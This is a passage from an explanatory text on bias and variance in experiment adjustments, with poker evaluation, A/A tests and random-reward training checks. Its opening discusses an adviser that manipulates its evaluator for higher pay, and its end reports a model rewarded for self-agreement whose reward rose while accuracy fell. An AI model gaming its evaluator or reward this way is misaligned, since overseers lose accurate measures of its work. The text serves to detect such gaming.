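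In practice some influence may leak through. Let ε be the largest difference that the leak can make to the probability of any evaluation result, compared with an evaluation free of the adviser's influence, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payment. Della Penna proves that the leak reduces the advantage of honesty by at most

2 × L × ε

If payments range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, honest advice remains best as long as it would earn at least 0.10 more than any dishonest alternative under a clean evaluation. No smaller margin is enough in general. Half of the margin covers what the adviser could gain through its own manipulation, and the other half covers what it could gain by telling a biased evaluator what that evaluator tends to favour.

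With the Brier score, the gain can be much smaller. Suppose the true chance of a favourable evaluation is 0.5, and the adviser can raise it to 0.55 by forecasting 0.55. The expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.2475, a gain of ε² = 0.0025, where ε = 0.05 is the increase in the chance.

Larger payments don't solve the problem, because they increase the reward for manipulation as much as the reward for honesty. They can help when the adviser has an outside interest in the decision, such as a commission on promotion B, since the commission stays the same while the payment for honest advice grows. Della Penna suggests basing the payment on an independent evaluation in a random share of cases, which reduces the leak itself in proportion to that share.

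These results are theorems, and Della Penna reports no experiments with trained models. Othman and Sandholm's problem also remains, even when every recorded outcome is correct. If the decision maker always follows the forecasts and sees only the chosen action's result, an adviser rewarded for accuracy can still gain by understating how well the better action would do.

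## Choosing an adjustment and checking it for bias

The head office can make most decisions about an adjustment before any profits arrive, when nobody knows which choice would favour which promotion. Beyond that, it only needs to check that the adjustment has the effect expected from its formula.

### A working order

1. State the quantity wanted. For the shops, this might be the average effect on quarterly profit of recommending A instead of B, counting every shop that received a recommendation.
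2. List the variables that might predict profit, with the date when each becomes known.
3. Ask of each variable whether the advice could have changed it. Last quarter's profit is safe because it came first, and regional demand is safe if the promotions are too small to affect it. Customer visits are not safe.
4. Estimate on old data how well the remaining variables predict profit.
5. Write down the variables, the periods, the formula and the treatment of missing records.
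6. Run the adjustment, and report the unadjusted result beside it.

The fourth step gives only a rough answer. With old records from 100 shops, an estimated correlation of 0.7 could be wrong by about 0.1 in either direction, so the experiment might need from 576 to 1,024 shops per group. Planning for the larger number is safer.

Drug trials follow the fifth step too. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, the 2023 guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, says companies should specify the covariates and the formula in advance, and that reviewers give this analysis more weight than any devised later. In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, FDA statistician Dan Rubin says companies should ideally decide before the trial starts, and at the latest before they unblind the results. The FDA also accepts an unadjusted analysis.

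The table lists the main methods by task.

| Task | Information available | Method | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an average | An earlier figure with a known population mean | Control variate | A wrong value for that mean |
| Compare randomised groups | The same outcome from before the advice | CUPED with a slope for each group | Very little, unless the advice reached the earlier period |
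| Compare randomised groups | Many earlier variables | Machine-learned prediction with cross-fitting | Training the model on the outcomes it corrects |
| Compare randomised groups | Variables recorded during the experiment | Linear adjustment | Any effect of the advice on those variables |
| Estimate an average or an effect | Forecasts for many cases, outcomes for a few | Prediction-powered inference | Outcomes that are not a random sample |
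| Estimate an effect years ahead | Early results, and older records of early and late results | Surrogate index | Effects that bypass the early results, and hidden traits |
| Train on one outcome per case | Earlier records | Predicted baseline | Fitting the baseline to the current batch |
| Train on several answers per prompt | A reward for each answer | Mean of the other answers | Dividing by the standard deviation, or dropping uniform groups |
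| Train when cases share luck | Figures that arrive later | Hindsight baseline | Any effect of the advice on those figures |
| Evaluate a game player | Exact probabilities of chance events | Advantage sum or AIVAT | Fitting the values to the games under evaluation |
| Compare forecasters | Outcomes of the same questions | Difference in Brier or log scores | Forecasters who influence the events |
| Compare forecasters early | A better-informed forecast | Proxy scoring | Errors in the proxy's average |
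| Reward recommendations and predictions together | The result of the chosen action only | Decision scoring rule | Advisers who influence the measurement |

A machine-learned prediction can be worth the extra work when the records are detailed. Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, used cross-fitting on experiments at LinkedIn. In the best cases, this cut the variance by 80% compared with the plain difference and by 30% compared with CUPED.

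### What happens when the evaluator fits the adjustment afterwards

Kim and Sandholm showed how badly an evaluator can go wrong by skipping the fifth step. They adjusted each player's winnings for the luck of the cards in the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. This adjustment relies on a value function, which gives an estimated value for each position. Kim and Sandholm gave every position they needed its own adjustable value, rather than taking the values from poker theory or earlier games. They then changed the values step by step to make the adjusted winnings vary as little as possible.

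After 250 steps, all 14 players appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Poker players consider 100 a very large win rate. The standard errors ranged from 25 to 113, so the results looked precise. Pluribus, for example, appeared to win 2,062 with a standard error of 25, but its raw result was a loss of 70 with a standard error of 88.

In a second experiment, they trained two value functions for each player, one to make the player look like a loser and the other to make the same player look like a winner. Ten training steps were enough to give all 14 players a statistically significant loss with one function and a significant win with the other, on the same hands. Pluribus finished 95 standard errors below zero with the first and 93 above zero with the second. Even the least extreme of the 28 results was almost 20 standard errors from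 zero.

This is consistent with the proof by Burch and colleagues that the correction is unbiased whatever values the evaluator uses, because their proof is for an "arbitrary fixed value function". The proof averages over all the hands that chance could have dealt, using the same values for each.

In the three-card example, the player wins 5 on average with a king, loses 1 with a queen and loses 4 with a jack. Suppose the evaluator values the jack at −9 and the other two cards at 0. The average value is −3, so the luck is −6 for the jack and 3 for each of the others. Subtracting this luck from the average results gives 2 for the king, −4 for the queen and 2 for the jack. The adjusted results still correctly average zero, even though the evaluator's card values are absurd.

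Now suppose the evaluator chooses the values after seeing the card. The evaluator values the dealt card at 4.5 if it is a king, −4.5 if it is a queen and −9 if it is a jack, and values the other two cards at 0. The adjusted result is then 2 for every card, so the variance is zero, but the average is 2 instead of 0. The bias arises because the evaluator switches between sets of values depending on the deal. Any one of these sets would be unbiased if the evaluator applied it to every deal.

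Burch and colleagues want an unbiased method so that players can't look better by adapting their play to it. This doesn't protect against an evaluator who adjusts the method to fit the results. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation in which this happened, and they stress that the original Pluribus result was correct.

The damage depends on how much freedom the fitting allows. In the earlier example, estimating a single coefficient from 100 shops gave a bias of about 0.04. Kim and Sandholm allowed more freedom by fitting a separate value for every position. Tucker and colleagues point out that, in training, fitting a powerful network to the current batch can reduce the learning signal to zero.

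### When a small bias is worth accepting

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth, so accuracy depends on bias and variance together. The usual measure is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The formula follows from writing each error as the bias plus the estimate's deviation from its average. When we square this sum, the cross term averages to zero.

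Suppose a method lowers the variance of the estimated effect of promotion A from 800/n to 80/n, where n is the number of shops in each group, but adds a bias of 0.5. Its mean squared error is 80/n + 0.25, which is smaller than 800/n when each group has fewer than 2,880 shops.

| Shops per group | Unadjusted | Biased method | Unbiased adjustment for last quarter's profit and regional demand |
|---|---|---|---|
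| 100 | 8.00 | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| 352 | 2.27 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 2,880 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The last column shows that the unadjusted estimate is often the wrong benchmark for the biased method. If the head office can safely adjust for last quarter's profit and regional demand, the biased method is more accurate than the safely adjusted estimate only up to 352 shops per group.

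A lower mean squared error also doesn't make the confidence interval valid. With 1,600 shops per group, the biased method's bias is more than twice its standard error of 0.22, so its 95% interval would contain the true effect only 39% of the time. The estimate may be good enough for choosing a promotion, but not for stating how much it earns.

In practice, nobody knows that the bias is 0.5. If it were 1, the limit of 2,880 would fall to 720, so an analyst needs a credible upper bound on the bias before accepting it.

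In a separate experiment, Kim and Sandholm accepted a small bias to reduce noise. They learned poker values from some hands and used them to correct the results of others, giving less weight to hands where the values were uncertain. The raw winnings had a standard error of 88. The unweighted correction raised it to 99, while the weighted correction lowered it to 75 and added an estimated bias of only 3. For the same precision, the weighted correction would need about 27% fewer hands than the raw winnings and 43% fewer than the unweighted correction.

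Biased gradient estimates have had mixed results in training. Tucker and colleagues traced one published method's advantage to code that rescaled part of the gradient estimate but not the term that corrects its bias. The biased code outperformed a standard method on two simulated movement tasks, but a corrected version only matched the standard method. Another biased method performed best on a simulated humanoid but was unstable on a different task.

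### Placebo experiments

In a placebo experiment, usually called an A/A test, both groups receive the same treatment, so the true effect is zero. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) describes such tests as routine at companies that run experiments. An analyst can also simulate them easily with old data. For the shops, the analyst would take a quarter when every shop ran the same promotion, split the shops at random 1,000 times, and run the full adjustment each time.

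About 50 of the 1,000 splits should give a significant difference at the 5% level. More generally, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect.)

Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes 200 simulated splits for each metric. A healthy metric gave 9 significant results, close to the expected 10. For one faulty metric, all 200 p-values were close to 0.32, because a logging error had credited one user with over a million clicks. In a group of n users, one enormous value M shifts the mean by M/n and raises the standard error to about M/n. The difference is therefore always about one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.32, so real effects on that metric would have gone unnoticed.

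Another metric recorded an action that only 15 users had taken. Numerically, 15 users can divide between two groups in only eight ways, from 15 and 0 to 8 and 7, so the 200 splits produced just eight different p-values. In a typical Microsoft product, 10–15% of metrics failed the test, and in some products up to 30% did.

Large samples don't guarantee that a placebo test will pass. In *t-Testing the Waters*, Jeunen (2025) ran 5,000 placebo comparisons for each of 50 kinds of event, with about a million users per group. Most kinds of event passed, but several failed clearly. Rare events and skewed distributions failed more often, but neither feature reliably predicted which events would fail. *Beyond Normality* (2025) cites A/A tests by Kohavi and Longbotham in which the false-alarm rate reached 30% instead of the intended 5%.

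The simulated analysis has to include every choice the analyst would make with real data. If the analyst would report either the plain or the CUPED estimate, whichever is significant, about 80 of the 1,000 splits will give a false alarm.

Placebo experiments miss some biases. Adjusting for customer visits would pass, because visits don't differ between groups when no advice has changed them. Placebo experiments can also miss effects that spill over from one group to the other. *When Does Interference Matter?* shows that in a model of a platform with limited stock, the false-alarm rate stays at the intended level even though customers affect one another.

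A related check helps when a real experiment gives a puzzling result. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a change to how the Edge browser stored data. Users should not have noticed the change, but a key measure of engagement fell (p = 0.01). In such cases, Microsoft's analysts compare the same two groups in the period before the experiment. If the groups already differed, chance imbalance is a likely but unproven explanation.

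### Shuffled labels and planted effects

An analyst can also test the adjustment on data from the real experiment by shuffling the record of which shops received which advice. If the coin toss assigned whole regions, the analyst has to shuffle whole regions. After each shuffle, the analyst repeats the whole adjustment, including any model fitting. The estimates should centre on zero, with a spread that matches the reported standard error. If the reported standard error for CUPED is 0.5 and the shuffled estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8, the reported figure is too small.

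Shuffling can't detect an adjustment that erases real effects. If a model has memorised every shop's profit, the estimated effect is zero with shuffled labels, as it should be, but it is also zero with the true labels. To catch this, the analyst can add a known effect, such as 2, to every profit in one placebo group. A sound adjustment recovers 2 on average, while the memorising model still gives zero. Microsoft ran a simulation like this with a true effect of 2.5, and the CUPED estimates clustered more tightly around 2.5 than the plain differences did.

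The planted effect has to include the mechanism that the analyst suspects of causing bias. Adding 2 to profits alone leaves customer visits unchanged, so an adjustment for visits would pass the check even if it biases the real estimate. If the analyst also adds 50 visits per shop, and those visits account for 1.5 of the 2, the adjusted estimate averages 0.5 instead of 2, which reveals the bias.

### Random rewards as a placebo for training

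A developer can test a training procedure by replacing the rewards with coin tosses. The rewards then contain no information about which answers are better, and the average policy gradient is zero. If the model improves anyway, something other than the rewards is responsible.

In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward run, a developer would have attributed far too much of the gain to the rewards being correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the gains largely disappeared on a newer test and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the cause was a bias in GRPO's limits on updates, the model's earlier exposure to the test questions, or the strength of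 the starting model.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The prompt mattered too. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A placebo run is therefore a fair comparison only if it uses the same starting model and prompts as the real run. The developer also needs several runs because results vary so much between them.

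### Testing whether a variable predicts the advice

If the advice can't affect a variable, that variable shouldn't help predict which advice a shop received once the policy's inputs are known. An analyst can check this for regional demand by training a model to predict the promotion from demand and the policy's inputs, then testing it on new shops. If the model predicts the promotion better than the policy's own probabilities do, the developer should leave demand out of the baseline.

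Comparing group averages is also a way to check for bias in a randomised experiment. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines whether two versions of an advertisement reached different kinds of people. In three large tests, about 5% of the comparisons of user characteristics were statistically significant, which is what we would expect from chance alone.

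Group sizes are also worth checking. If an analyst drops 320 of 1,600 A shops because their owners ignored the advice, 1,280 shops remain, compared with 1,600 in the other group. Assigning shops by a fair coin would almost never produce such an uneven split, which is about six standard deviations from equal. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes eBay's automatic alerts for such imbalances, which cover hundreds of experiments a day.

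As with the variables recorded during Etsy's experiments, a pass is only weak evidence.

### Comparing with raw outcomes

The adjusted and unadjusted estimates should differ only by chance. If the adjustment uses the best coefficient, the variance of the gap between them is the unadjusted variance minus the adjusted variance. In the experiment with 816 shops per group, the estimates were 1.2 and 2.0. The standard error of the gap was 0.69, so chance could easily explain a gap of 0.8.

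For Pluribus, the raw result of −70 and the published AIVAT result of 48 (standard error 25) differ by 118, or about 1.4 standard errors. Kim and Sandholm's deliberately overfitted result of 2,062 is more than 20 standard errors from the raw result, so this check alone would have detected the bias. The check is less sensitive to small biases. Adjusting for customer visits with 1,600 shops per group would shift the estimate by about 3.5 standard errors, which the check would usually detect, but it would normally miss a shift of one standard error.

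An analyst who fits a model should hold back some raw outcomes to test it. For example, the analyst could fit the model to 80% of the shops, finalise it and then apply it to the rest. If the model removes much less variance there than in the shops used for fitting, it has fitted chance variation in those shops. In the shop example, no model based only on earlier records can leave a variance below 204, so an apparent variance of 150 would indicate a problem. The held-back outcomes provide an independent check only once, because an analyst who changes the model after seeing the result is now fitting it to those outcomes too.

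In training, the equivalent is a trustworthy measure of success that the developer never uses as a reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a measure beside the training reward. They describe a run in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Its reward kept rising, but within about 260 steps the share of rewards that were correct fell from 0.80 to 0.48.
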